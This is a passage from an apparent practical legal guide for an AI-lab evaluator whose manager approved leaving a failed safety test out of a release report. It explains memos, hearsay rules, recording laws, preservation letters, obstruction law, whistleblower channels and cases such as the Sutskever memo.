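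If she has already exported the channel, deleting the irrelevant part could be spoliation if she expects a lawsuit, and the company could accuse her of hiding how much she took. She should stop reading and sharing the export and let her lawyer decide how to separate the relevant thread and what to do with the rest.

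## What makes a personal memo useful as evidence?

If the evaluator decides not to copy the thread, she can still write down what she read. A contemporaneous memo is a dated note that a witness writes during an event or soon after. It carries less legal risk than a screenshot, and it will still exist after day 30. But it proves less than many people expect, and the company's lawyers may read it.

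A memo records the date, the people involved and wording that the evaluator would otherwise forget within weeks. It can also help show what she believed at the time, which matters because a retaliation claim depends on her reasonable belief.

### How a memo reaches a court

Federal courts generally exclude hearsay. U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024) defines it as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that someone offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. The evaluator's memo is hearsay if she offers it to prove what happened in the thread, so she can't simply hand it to the jury and has to use one of several narrower rules.

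Suppose that at trial two years later, she cannot remember who else was in the thread. Under Rule 612, her lawyer can show her the memo to refresh her memory. She reads it silently, puts it down and testifies from what she now remembers. This does not make the memo evidence. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 612. Writing or object used to refresh memory* (2026), which covers that state's courts, advises against reading such a writing to the jury or showing it to them. But the company's lawyers may inspect the memo, question her about it and put the relevant parts into evidence. If she looked at it only before testifying, they get those rights when the judge decides that justice requires it.

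If reading the memo doesn't restore the employee's memory, Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, lets her lawyer read it aloud to the jury. She must have once known the facts, must no longer recall them well enough to testify fully and accurately, and must have written the memo while they were fresh in her mind. She must also satisfy the judge that the memo is accurate. The jurors hear it but don't receive it as an exhibit unless the company offers it.

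The date matters most if the company accuses her of inventing the story after it fired her. Under Rule 801(d)(1)(B), she can respond with an earlier statement that matches her testimony, as long as the company can cross-examine her about that statement. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a statement used to rebut such a charge must predate the alleged motive to lie. A memo she wrote the evening she read the thread would predate a dismissal in June, but it would come too late if the company said she had resented her manager since a bad review in January. A court can also admit the memo under the same rule if the company attacks her credibility on another ground, such as a poor memory.

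The manager's words inside the memo raise a separate hearsay problem, because Rule 805 requires a ground for admitting each statement. Rule 801(d)(2)(D) usually provides one. Under that rule, an employee's statement about a matter within the scope of their job, made while they still worked there, is not hearsay when someone offers it against the employer. Deciding what goes into the release report is part of this manager's job, but a remark about the report by an engineer on an unrelated team might not qualify.

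California's state courts, which hear many claims under section 1102.5, are stricter. Section 1222 of the state's Evidence Code requires that the employer authorized the speaker to make statements on its behalf, and judges tend to look for someone senior. The evaluator has another argument in either court. "Leave it out" is an instruction, which does not assert anything that could be true or false, so it may not be hearsay.

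Because the thread was a written document, the company could also object that she must produce the original. Under Rule 1004, she doesn't have to if every original is lost or destroyed, unless she destroyed it in bad faith. She is also excused if the company had the thread, knew it would be a subject of proof at trial, and did not produce it. If the company denies that the thread existed or disputes her account of it, the jury decides those questions under Rule 1008. None of this applies to an unrecorded call, since there was never a document to produce.

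A recent rule change makes notes of conversations with other witnesses more useful. Suppose a colleague who has left the company tells the evaluator that the manager pressured him to drop the test, then denies it at trial. Under the existing rule, a federal jury can generally treat what he told the evaluator only as a reason to doubt him, unless he said it under oath in a proceeding or deposition. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that will remove the oath requirement on 1 December 2026 unless Congress blocks it. The jury could then accept his earlier statement as true. The rulemakers reasoned in a note from U.S. Courts that an unrecorded statement is no harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact. That is true as a matter of law, but jurors would still have to choose between the evaluator's memory of the conversation and the colleague's, and a dated memo gives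 them a reason to prefer the evaluator's.

Many disputes never reach a court that applies these rules. Formal evidence rules don't bind arbitrators or the Labor Department judges who hear Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. An investigator at the SEC or the California attorney general's office can read the memo as soon as it arrives and use it to decide which records to demand.

### Why the deleted thread would be stronger

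The thread contains the manager's own words, with the sender and time that the company's system recorded. A screenshot preserves most of that. Under the federal rules of evidence, any readable output that accurately reflects electronic information counts as an original, and the evaluator can authenticate a screenshot by testifying that it matches what she saw.

An employee's memo gives the jury only her version, and she may be asking them for money. Her manager might admit that the conversation took place but say that he agreed to leave the test out of a summary table, not the whole report. Jurors could quickly resolve that dispute by reading the message thread, but not by reading her memo, because she may have misread the exchange or missed an earlier message that explained it.

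Her memo becomes more persuasive when other evidence supports it. Anyone can check whether the published report mentions the test. The colleague who asked the question can testify, and the draft report may have a version history showing when someone deleted a paragraph. If the company destroyed the thread after it had a duty to keep it, the memo could also help her obtain a remedy under Rule 37(e), because a judge needs some idea of what the lost messages contained before deciding that their loss hurt her case.

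### A sample memo

The evaluator might write something like this on the day she reads the thread. The names are fictional.

> I wrote this at home, from memory, on Tuesday 3 March 2026, from 8:40 to 9:05 pm. At about 3:15 pm today I read a thread in our release channel. Dana Reyes (my manager) and Tom Hale (who is drafting the release report) were posting. I posted nothing. Tom asked whether we could leave out the failed test, meaning the result I filed on 26 February. Dana answered, "Fine, leave it out," and added something about running it again after launch. I am sure of the quoted words but not of the rest. I take this to mean that the published report will not mention the failure. Dana gave no reason, and I don't know whether she had asked anyone else. She has included failed tests in earlier reports. She and I disagreed about my schedule last week. The test concerns a risk named in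 the framework that the company publishes. The thread will be deleted on 2 April. I have not copied it or told anyone about it.

| Part of the memo | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| When and where she wrote it | Supports her claim that the events were fresh, and dates the memo before any dismissal |
| Full names and roles | Identifies witnesses and shows that Reyes was doing her job when she answered |
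| Quotation marks around four words only | She can defend those words under oath, and a longer quotation would invite doubts about all of it |
| "I take this to mean" | Separates her inference from what she read, so the observation survives if the inference is wrong |
| Reyes's earlier reports and the argument over the schedule | The company would raise both anyway, and including them makes the memo look less like an attack |
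| The date of the test result | Lets an investigator find the result without the memo describing the model, method or score |
| The published framework | Tells a lawyer that SB 53 may apply, using a document that is already public |
| The deletion date | Gives a lawyer a deadline for asking the company to keep the thread |

The memo contains nothing a competitor could use, so the company would struggle to call it a trade secret, though most confidentiality agreements would still cover it. If she cut it down to "a worrying conversation with Dana", it would prove almost nothing.

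She should not add a legal conclusion such as "Dana committed fraud". She may be wrong about the law, and a lawyer cross-examining her could then focus on that mistake instead of the thread.

Once she has finished the memo, she should not edit it. If she remembers on Thursday that a third person joined the thread, she should write a new note with Thursday's date. If she edits the file after her dismissal, it no longer shows what she knew in March, and the company can ask what she changed. Deleting an embarrassing line is worse, because she has a duty to preserve evidence once she expects to sue. Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence*, a guide for employees considering whistleblowing, quotes the whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman advising people not to delete documents that reflect badly on them.

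The handbook also suggests recording the date of each attempt to fix the problem internally and of each act of retaliation. A series of such notes can be more useful than a single memo. If the evaluator complained on 5 March, received her first poor review on 12 March and lost access to the evaluation system on 16 March, the sequence would support her claim of retaliation.

### Where to keep notes, and who owns them

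The evaluator's test log belongs to the company under the usual assignment clause. Section 2860 of California's Labor Code supports the same result, because it gives an employer everything an employee acquires through her employment except her pay. But a federal court may admit the log as a business record because keeping it was a regular part of her work, while a private memo about one troubling conversation would rarely qualify.

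An employee has a stronger claim to own a private memo than to own meeting notes, so she should keep the two separate. If she mixes them in one notebook, the company can argue that it is entitled to the whole notebook when she leaves. A return-of-property clause may cover even a private memo if it records confidential facts.

An employee who keeps the memo on a company laptop avoids accusations that she removed information, but the company can read it, and she will lose access the day she is dismissed. Retrieving it in a hurry is also dangerous. Google dismissed the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell after she ran a script to collect notes from her work email. A paper notebook at home avoids both problems and keeps the memo off outside companies' servers, but anyone can backdate an entry.

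An employee has better proof of the memo's date if she sends it to a lawyer the evening she writes it. She should use a personal device and account because, as the Tech Worker Handbook warns, she could lose attorney-client privilege by using her employer's equipment. A lawyer is also the safest recipient if the memo has to include technical detail, since the federal trade-secret immunity may cover that disclosure.

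### When opponents can read them

In discovery, an opponent can demand a diary as well as business records. The copyright plaintiffs sought the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk obtained it for his own suit against the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted the journal in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial. In a September 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

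OpenAI complained in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had "cherry-picked" snippets that read very differently in context. Federal Rule 106 partly addresses this problem. If one side introduces part of a document, the other can require the introduction of any other part that the jury should, in fairness, consider with it. But an evaluator who relies on one page of her diary may then have to reveal the pages around it.

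The evaluator needs a hearsay exception to use her own memo as evidence, but the company can use it against her without one, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when the other side offers them.

A memo that an employee sends her lawyer in confidence to get legal advice is normally privileged. The work-product rule separately protects material that she or her lawyer prepares because she expects litigation, though a judge can order her to hand it over if the other side has a substantial need for it. According to Inman, notes taken at a lawyer's direction are "arguably protected", while notes she takes to do her job probably are not. Giving an old diary to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. Even if her memo is privileged, the company can still ask her under oath what she read in the thread.

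If she keeps a memo secret under this protection, she cannot also show it to the jury to support her story. If she uses it to refresh her memory before testifying, a judge may order her to produce it. A memo she wrote because a lawyer told her to is also easier to portray as preparation for a lawsuit, so the plain note from 3 March, written before she had spoken to anyone, may be more persuasive than a better-organized one from April. She may reasonably want both, and a lawyer can advise her on what belongs in each.

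### Recording a call

A recording would settle what someone said on a call, but secretly making one in California is usually a crime. Section 632 of the Penal Code forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents. A conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. A one-to-one video call about a failed test would normally qualify, while a company-wide meeting that the employer openly records would not. A separate section extends this ban to calls involving a mobile or cordless phone, even if they aren't confidential.

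A first offense can bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation and up to a year in jail. The people she recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. The recording may also be useless as evidence, because California law bars it in civil cases except to prove that someone made it illegally. A federal court hearing a federal claim might admit it, but she could still face prosecution or a lawsuit under state law.

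California allows a participant in a conversation to record it secretly to gather evidence that another participant is committing certain crimes, including extortion, kidnapping, bribery and violent felonies. A misleading safety report is not one of these crimes, though a threat of violence or an offer of a bribe to stay silent might be. State police and prosecutors can also direct someone to record for them.

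If the evaluator announces at the start of a call that she is recording and the others stay on the line, they have generally consented. She could also ask the organizer to turn on the company's own recording or transcription, but the company would control the file and keep it only as long as its retention policy allows. An AI note-taking app on her own phone is a poor substitute because it may send a confidential conversation to an outside company. It also has to capture the audio to produce a transcript, so the consent rule probably applies even if it saves only text.

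Federal law and most states, including New York, require only one participant's consent to record a call, and that participant can be the person recording. Recording a call to California can still be risky. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's all-party consent rule to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with Californian clients. An evaluator in New York who secretly recorded her manager in San Francisco could face the same argument. Even where recording is legal, it may break company policy and give her employer a reason to fire her.

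In the UK, an employee who records her own conversation generally commits no crime, and employment tribunals sometimes admit secret recordings. But in *Phoenix House v Stockman* (2019), an appeal tribunal considered that secretly recording a meeting would usually be misconduct. Germany makes secretly recording private speech a crime, so the EU whistleblower directive's immunity for acquiring information would not protect an employee who did so there.

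Notes typed during the call avoid these problems. They may be easier to use in court than a memo written that evening, because Rule 803(1) admits a description of an event that the writer made while perceiving it or immediately afterward, whether or not the writer still remembers the event.

### Ilya Sutskever's memos

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, wrote the best-known memo by an AI lab insider. It accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and it helped to remove him for five days. Sutskever described the memo in a deposition on 1 October 2025 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company.

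In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said the independent directors had asked him for the memo, and that one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots he used came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. The board removed Altman that November, then reinstated him after employees protested. Sutskever supported his return and expressed regret for his role in the removal.

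Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email, but Musk's lawyers had it by the time of the deposition and marked it as an exhibit. Sutskever had also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman, and he testified that his lawyers had a copy. If nobody had kept copies, the directors would have had only their memories of a document that had led them to fire a chief executive.

Accounts differ on the memo's length. The deposition and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) both put the memo about Altman at 52 pages, while other reports mention about 70. The larger figure may combine the Altman and Brockman memos, but nobody has publicly confirmed that, and the deposition does not give the Brockman memo's length.

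OpenAI's lawyer focused on how little Sutskever had seen himself. The memo alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. Sutskever admitted that he had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, and that he had not checked it. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him, according to Tech Brew. The memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model needed review by OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to the company lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and he did not know whether the board had reviewed the model. He testified that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

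*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's video testimony, which the court heard in May 2026. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her testimony carries more weight than Sutskever's memo because she, unlike him, took part in the conversation. The memo was still useful in 2023, since it identified her and others as people the directors should question. Sutskever did not know whether the directors had followed his suggestions to speak to two other employees.

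Sutskever confirmed the memo when he testified at the trial on 11 May. He still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, which gave him some reason to favor the company and makes his criticism of its chief executive somewhat more credible. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the episode to challenge Altman's honesty. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman answered "I believe so" when Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman called himself honest, attributed the board's complaints partly to "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board".

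The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk planned to appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). The verdict concerned what OpenAI owed Musk, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the memo. After Altman's return, an outside law firm investigated the board's decision but, according to Tech Brew, produced no written report. The memo, the screenshots and the sworn testimony are therefore much of the evidence the public has.

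### Dario Amodei's notes

Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, kept more than 200 pages of notes while at OpenAI. They became public through the press. *The New Yorker* drew on them and on Sutskever's memos for an April 2026 investigation of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarized the investigation as describing an accumulation of alleged deceptions. The notes are not known to have been used as evidence in Musk's trial.

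Amodei had pressed for a promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building advanced AI safely, and would help it instead. According to his notes, he discovered as Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was closing that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger with such a rival. A note like this is valuable because a reader can compare it with the contract. His conclusion that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" is an opinion that no document could confirm.

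Andrew Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Ronan Farrow found no single decisive proof in their investigation, only many small incidents that critics saw as a pattern. Long-running notes are well suited to showing such a pattern, since each incident may look too minor to report when it happens. But the note-taker can easily record only the incidents that fit the pattern. Farrow said Altman had acknowledged some problems of the kind critics described, linked them to a wish to please people and said he had changed.

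Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, which gives him a motive to criticize Altman. He wrote the notes before he had that company to promote, so they are more credible than anything he might write about Altman today. But he already disagreed with Altman when he wrote at least some of them, the public has seen only the passages that journalists selected, and no lawyer is known to have questioned him about them under oath.

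## How can evidence be secured without the employee keeping copies?

A memo preserves what the evaluator remembers, but only the company can preserve the thread itself. Without copying it, she has to persuade the company to stop the deletion timer before day 30, or get someone with legal power to demand the thread. Most ways of doing either reveal that somebody is worried, which puts her job at some risk.

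### Reporting the problem in writing

The simplest step is an email to the company's compliance team or legal department that restates the exchange and asks for an answer. The evaluator, whose manager is Dana Reyes, might write:

> On 3 March, Tom Hale asked in the release channel whether we could leave the failed test I filed on 26 February out of the report. Dana Reyes answered, "Fine, leave it out." The test concerns a risk in our published framework, so I believe omitting it may violate SB 53. Have I misunderstood? Will the report include the test? The thread will be deleted on 2 April. Please keep it, and confirm within a week that you have.

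This email creates a dated company record of the manager's key words and proves that the company knew of her concern. It stays on company systems and goes only to people entitled to read it, so it should not breach her confidentiality agreement. Section 1102.5 should protect it because it names a suspected violation and goes to staff who can investigate. If she had written only that she felt uncomfortable, the company could later deny that she had reported a violation.

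A reply to the questions may replace some of the lost evidence. If Reyes writes back that the test was too unreliable to publish, she has confirmed the decision and given a reason for it. If she writes that she meant only the summary table, the evaluator learns of a possible misunderstanding while the thread that could settle it still exists. Silence proves much less. Under federal evidence rules, a failure to object sometimes counts as agreement, but only where a reasonable person would have objected, and judges know that people ignore emails for many reasons.

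Sending the email could also alert the people involved. If compliance staff forward it to Reyes and the chat system lets her delete messages by hand, the thread could be gone that afternoon. The email itself may be set for deletion, and the evaluator will lose access to it if the company dismisses her. The evaluator can reduce that problem by noting at home when she sent it, to whom, and any case number she received. She could instead report anonymously through the internal channel that SB 53 requires of large developers, but it would then be harder to prove that the company knew who had complained.

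An internal report does not necessarily oblige the company to keep the thread. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a New York federal judge held that a bank's duty to preserve evidence began four months before an employee filed her discrimination charge, because her managers already expected her to sue. Some had labeled emails about her as attorney-client privileged, although no lawyer was on them. But the judge also said that a whole firm does not normally have to preserve evidence just because one or two employees think a colleague might sue. The evaluator's email gives the company better notice than gossip would, but it may still not be enough to trigger the duty.

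### A list of records to demand

Tech Worker Handbook quotes advice from the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn that employees, while they still work at the company, should list the materials an investigator should subpoena. The list matters because a federal litigant has to describe the documents it wants with "reasonable particularity". A company would find it hard to refuse a request for one thread from one afternoon as too burdensome, but could spend months disputing a request for everything about safety testing.

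The evaluator's list could be short:

| Record | Where it is | Who can confirm it | When it may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread about the failed test, 3 March, about 3:15 pm | Release channel in the company chat system | Reyes, Hale | 2 April |
| Failed test result, filed 26 February | Evaluation system | The evaluator | Unknown |
| Drafts of the release report | Shared documents, with version history | Hale | Unknown |
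| Chat retention policy | Internal policy site | Technical staff | When the company revises it |

The last three records may still exist after the thread is gone, and together they could show that someone removed a failed test from the draft after 3 March. The retention policy belongs on the list because investigators now ask about it. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department revised their standard requests in January 2024, Miller Canfield told companies in *FTC and DOJ Emphasize Companies’ Duty to Preserve Ephemeral Messaging* to expect questions about which messaging apps their staff use and how long they keep the data.

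The list may contain confidential information, such as a project's code name, so she should keep it as bare as this one and give it only to her lawyer or an agency. She should list records she knows from her own work, not search other teams' folders for more. The list does not stop the deletion timer. Unless someone acts on it by 2 April, the thread will be deleted, and an investigator will be able to use the list only to see where the thread was.

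### A lawyer's preservation letter

A preservation letter asks a company to keep specified records because a legal dispute is likely. The letter's content, not its heading, determines whether it triggers a duty to keep them. Mayer Brown (2019) summarizes guidelines from the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, under which the duty arises when a company is on notice of a "credible probability" that it will become involved in litigation. A letter that only expresses concern about AI safety may not meet that test.

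The evaluator's lawyer should include:

1. whom the lawyer represents, or that the client is an employee who is withholding her name for now
2. what happened, which law the company may have broken, and what lawsuit or investigation is likely to follow
3. the records on her list, with their dates and locations
4. the custodians, including Reyes, Hale and whoever runs the chat system
5. a request to switch off automatic deletion in every app they used for this work, including apps on personal phones
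6. the date when the thread will be deleted, and an earlier date for written confirmation that it is safe

For the fifth item, the lawyer can use the FTC's definition of messaging applications. Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ clarify preservation obligations for instant messaging platforms* quotes it as covering email, chats and texts "whether for ephemeral or non-ephemeral messaging". This wording makes it harder for a company to say it thought "documents" meant only files.

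The letter should go to the general counsel, not to Reyes. Under the Sedona guidelines, reproduced in a Cleveland State University handout, getting news of a threatened lawsuit to a responsible decision maker is a sign of good faith. A company whose top lawyer received the letter can't easily blame a lost message on poor communication.

The second item is the hardest for the evaluator, because she has no retaliation claim while she still has her job, and only the state attorney general can enforce SB 53's reporting duties. Her lawyer would have to argue that a state investigation is likely because she has reported the omission or is about to. That argument is respectable, but it would be much stronger if the company had already punished her. California's ethics rules also forbid lawyers from threatening criminal or administrative charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute, so the letter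 should ask for preservation without offering to withhold a report in return for a settlement.

A company can ignore a preservation letter because it is not a court order. If the thread then disappears, the letter would support a later request for sanctions under Rule 37(e). To get an order before the deletion, she would normally have to file a lawsuit and ask for emergency relief. Someone who cannot yet sue can petition a court to preserve evidence under Federal Rule 27, but she normally has to give the other side at least 21 days' notice of the hearing. She would have to serve the petition by day 9 to be heard by day 30.

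Sending the letter also shows that she expects litigation herself, so from then on she has to preserve her own notes and messages.

### When destroying records is a crime

Under section 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. Congress enacted it in 2002, after Arthur Andersen shredded its Enron documents. Proskauer notes that courts had interpreted an older obstruction law as requiring a close link to a pending judicial proceeding, but section 1519 has no such limit. According to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1519*, the section also covers destroying records in "contemplation" of a federal matter, so a manager can commit the crime before any agency has opened an investigation.

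Prosecutors still have to prove intent. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, requires that obstruction be a substantial purpose of the act, but not necessarily the only one. Prosecutors must also prove that the act succeeded. In *United States v. Katakis* (2015), the court upheld an acquittal because the government had not shown that the defendant deleted his emails, and moving them to a "deleted items" folder did not count as concealing them.

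If Reyes heard that the SEC was asking about the failed test and deleted the thread by hand to keep it from investigators, her conduct would fit the statute well. The statute would not cover a thread that was lost because nobody thought about the deletion timer. It is less clear whether it covers a general counsel who reads the preservation letter, expects a federal inquiry and deliberately lets the timer run. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that leaving a timer on amounts to destroying the record.

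The investigation must also concern a federal matter. A securities investigation by the SEC or a consumer-deception case at the FTC would qualify, but an inquiry by California's attorney general into a breach of SB 53 would not by itself. California has its own law against destroying evidence, but a violation is a misdemeanor, and the law applies only when the person knows the record is about to be produced in a trial, inquiry or investigation.

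Prosecutors rarely use section 1519. *18 USC Sec. 1519*, from TRAC, a research organization that tracks federal enforcement, shows 12 prosecutions in the first half of fiscal 2025. The statute helps the evaluator more by giving the company's lawyers a reason to take the letter seriously than by providing a remedy once the thread is gone.

### Going to an agency early

An agency can demand records that an employee has no right to take. According to the SEC, a tip must name at least one subject and describe the alleged wrongdoing, but supporting documents are optional. The evaluator's memo and list would be enough to start the process without the thread. If she wants to be eligible for a whistleblower award and remain anonymous, a lawyer has to submit the tip for her.

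The tip should begin with the date the records will be deleted and ask the agency to immediately send the company a preservation request. SEC staff can ask a company to keep records voluntarily, but they need formal authority from the agency to issue subpoenas. California's attorney general can also subpoena records in an investigation. Contact from either office should prompt the company to issue a litigation hold.

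Preservation demands now routinely cover chats. Covington's *Antitrust agencies clarify their position on companies preservation obligations* (2024) describes how the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division added ephemeral messaging to their standard preservation letters. A Justice Department official warned that failing to produce such messages "may result in obstruction of justice charges", according to BakerHostetler's *FTC and DOJ update guidance regarding preservation of data from collaboration tools* (2024). These changes concern competition cases, but they make it harder for any large company to claim it thought it didn't have to preserve chats.

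An agency may not act within 30 days, or may decide that the omission is outside its authority. It can also accidentally expose her. If only a few people read the thread and an agency asks for it by date and time, the company can guess who reported it. A broader request for all messages about the release report would hide her better, but the company would take longer to comply and might resist.

### The Psst Safe

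Employees who are not ready to report can leave an account of their concerns with Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024 to support whistleblowers in technology and government. Its online Safe, opened in January 2025, is meant to work as an information escrow, in which a third party keeps a report sealed until an agreed condition is met, usually the arrival of a second report about the same problem. This is intended to solve the "first-mover problem", in which several colleagues may share a worry but nobody wants to speak first.

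Psst asks the depositor to describe her concern and tag it with the organization, department and type of concern. The account stays encrypted while Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. If two deposits appear to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each depositor separately to discuss legal options. Neither learns the other's identity without the other's consent. A depositor who doesn't want to wait can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately for free.

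Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a prototype that would match reports without human involvement. It splits each encrypted report into fragments on independent servers, which release them only when enough reports with the same company and issue tags have arrived. Trapp explains in *Selfhood in the Shadows* that no single server could then read a report or release it early. The design depends on people choosing the same tag, so if the evaluator chose "AI safety" and a colleague in finance chose "fraud", their reports about the same failed test might never match. Psst's *Safe* still describes automated pattern recognition as a feature of upcoming versions.

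The Safe has had few users. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, from a network of investigative journalists, reports about 100 requests for support in Psst's first year, including 55 employees' submissions to the Safe, and at least one match. Most people asked to speak to a lawyer right away. With so few deposits spread across an industry and the government, the evaluator is unlikely to get a match within 30 days. She should request the immediate consultation, since Psst aims to respond within three business days.

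### What privilege, encryption and contracts cover

Encryption keeps anyone without the key, such as a hacker, from reading a deposit. Attorney-client privilege doesn't stop hackers, but it limits what a court can order the depositor or her lawyer to reveal. A deposit can have one protection without the other. TIME reported at the Safe's launch that one of Psst's lawyers had the decryption key and that an opponent could sue to obtain it. Encryption wouldn't protect a deposit against a court order to decrypt it, so Psst would have to rely on privilege.

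Psst's terms link privilege to the depositor's intention to seek legal advice, which she confirms by asking for a lawyer now or after a match. Her claim to privilege is clearer if she asks now. If she waits for a match that never comes, no lawyer will have advised her, though she could argue that she wrote the account to get advice. The Safe's entry page also offers to store a date-stamped account without sharing it with anyone. Privilege is doubtful for such an account, which would be a private record on someone else's server, even though Psst describes material in the Safe generally as "protected under legal privilege". GIJN reported that this storage option was not yet working, and Psst's newer description omits it, so she should check with Psst before relying on it.

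Depositing confidential documents could still breach the evaluator's contract, even if the deposit is encrypted and privileged, because she would have to copy them and give them to an outside organization. The trade-secret immunity might not protect her either, because a sealed deposit that no lawyer has opened may not count as a disclosure to an attorney. The immunity also doesn't cover concerns about legal but harmful conduct, which Psst accepts.

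Psst's rules reduce this risk. *Psst*, a profile by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), notes that the Safe does not accept "document dumps", and AIWI's *Psst.org* tells people to leave documents and attachments out of their first message. The Safe therefore preserves the evaluator's dated account, much as sending her memo to a lawyer would, but not the thread.

### Support organizations

AIWI offers a service for employees who aren't sure whether they have seen anything wrong. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, an employee anonymously submits a question that contains no confidential information or any detail that would identify her employer. AIWI then finds independent experts, sends them the question and relays their answers. In an example similar to the evaluator's problem, an employee whose lab does not publish its model evaluations asks when a lab should publish them, and receives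 answers over about three weeks.

The answer could help her judge whether omitting a failed test is unusual, and it might make her belief look more reasonable later. But waiting for it could take up most of her 30 days, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. The answer also would not preserve any record of the thread, so she should not wait for it before finding a lawyer.

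AIWI also refers employees to organizations that can represent or advise them. Its *Contact Hub* lists Psst, The Signals Network, Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project for people in the United States, and Protect for people in Britain. AIWI warns that its referral conversations are not legally privileged, so an employee asking which organization suits her should not describe what happened.

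Even a legal support group doesn't represent everyone who contacts it. The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* says that representation begins only after written notice and a signed agreement. The group also gets far more requests than it can take on. The Signals Network's *2025 in focus* counts 556 requests for support that year and 79 whistleblowers supported directly, about one for every seven requests. Another 220 people asked for help in the first three months of 2026, according to The Signals Network's *This is a wake up call* (2026). The evaluator should therefore contact several organizations on the same day, along with a private employment lawyer.

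She should also write those first messages herself. In The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI*, employment lawyer Dave Jochnowitz warns that clients who draft case summaries with AI tools may create legal problems for themselves. An AI lab employee might also be typing the summary into her employer's own product.

### The order for a 30-day timer

The days in this table count from 3 March, when the evaluator read the thread.

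| Days | Step | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write the memo and the record list | Fixes her memory and the location of the evidence |
| 1 to 3 | Contact several lawyers and support groups | Leaves time for some to refuse |
| 4 to 7 | With a lawyer, choose the law and the agency, then file the report | Starts the official process |
| Same day or the next | Lawyer sends the preservation letter to the general counsel | Gives the company notice with more than three weeks left |
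| 14 | Lawyer chases any missing confirmation and tells the agency | Builds the record of notice and may speed up the agency |
| 20 | If there is still no lawyer, send the internal email herself | Gives the company ten days to stop the timer |

The agency report comes before the letter because the letter will alert the company. If the omission may also have misled investors, the timing matters for another reason: Dodd-Frank protects her job only if she wrote to the SEC before the company retaliated.

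There is a good case for sending the internal email much sooner. It costs nothing, needs no lawyer, and may solve the problem if Reyes was just careless. If the chat system doesn't let users delete messages, an early email also adds little risk of losing the thread, so the employee could reasonably send it in the first week, after any SEC tip. If Reyes can delete the thread, it is safer to wait for a lawyer, whose letter can make the company's duty to preserve evidence clearer from the moment it learns of the problem.

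By about day 25 she will know whether anyone has confirmed that the thread is safe. If nobody has, her lawyer can advise her on whether to copy it after all or, if she has a claim to file, seek an emergency court order. If she does copy the thread, her unanswered requests would help explain why copying was necessary.

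## What has happened to AI employees who kept or shared internal material?

Most court rulings on copied documents involve insurers, banks and manufacturers. Only a few cases from AI and social media companies are public, and none is known to have led to a ruling on whether the employee acted lawfully. These cases show how employers react when they learn that an employee has kept or shared internal material, which usually matters to the employee long before a judge gets involved.

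### Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021

In January 2021 Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, ran a script that collected material from her corporate account. Press reports said she was looking for messages showing how Google had treated Timnit Gebru, the team's other leader. Gebru had left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

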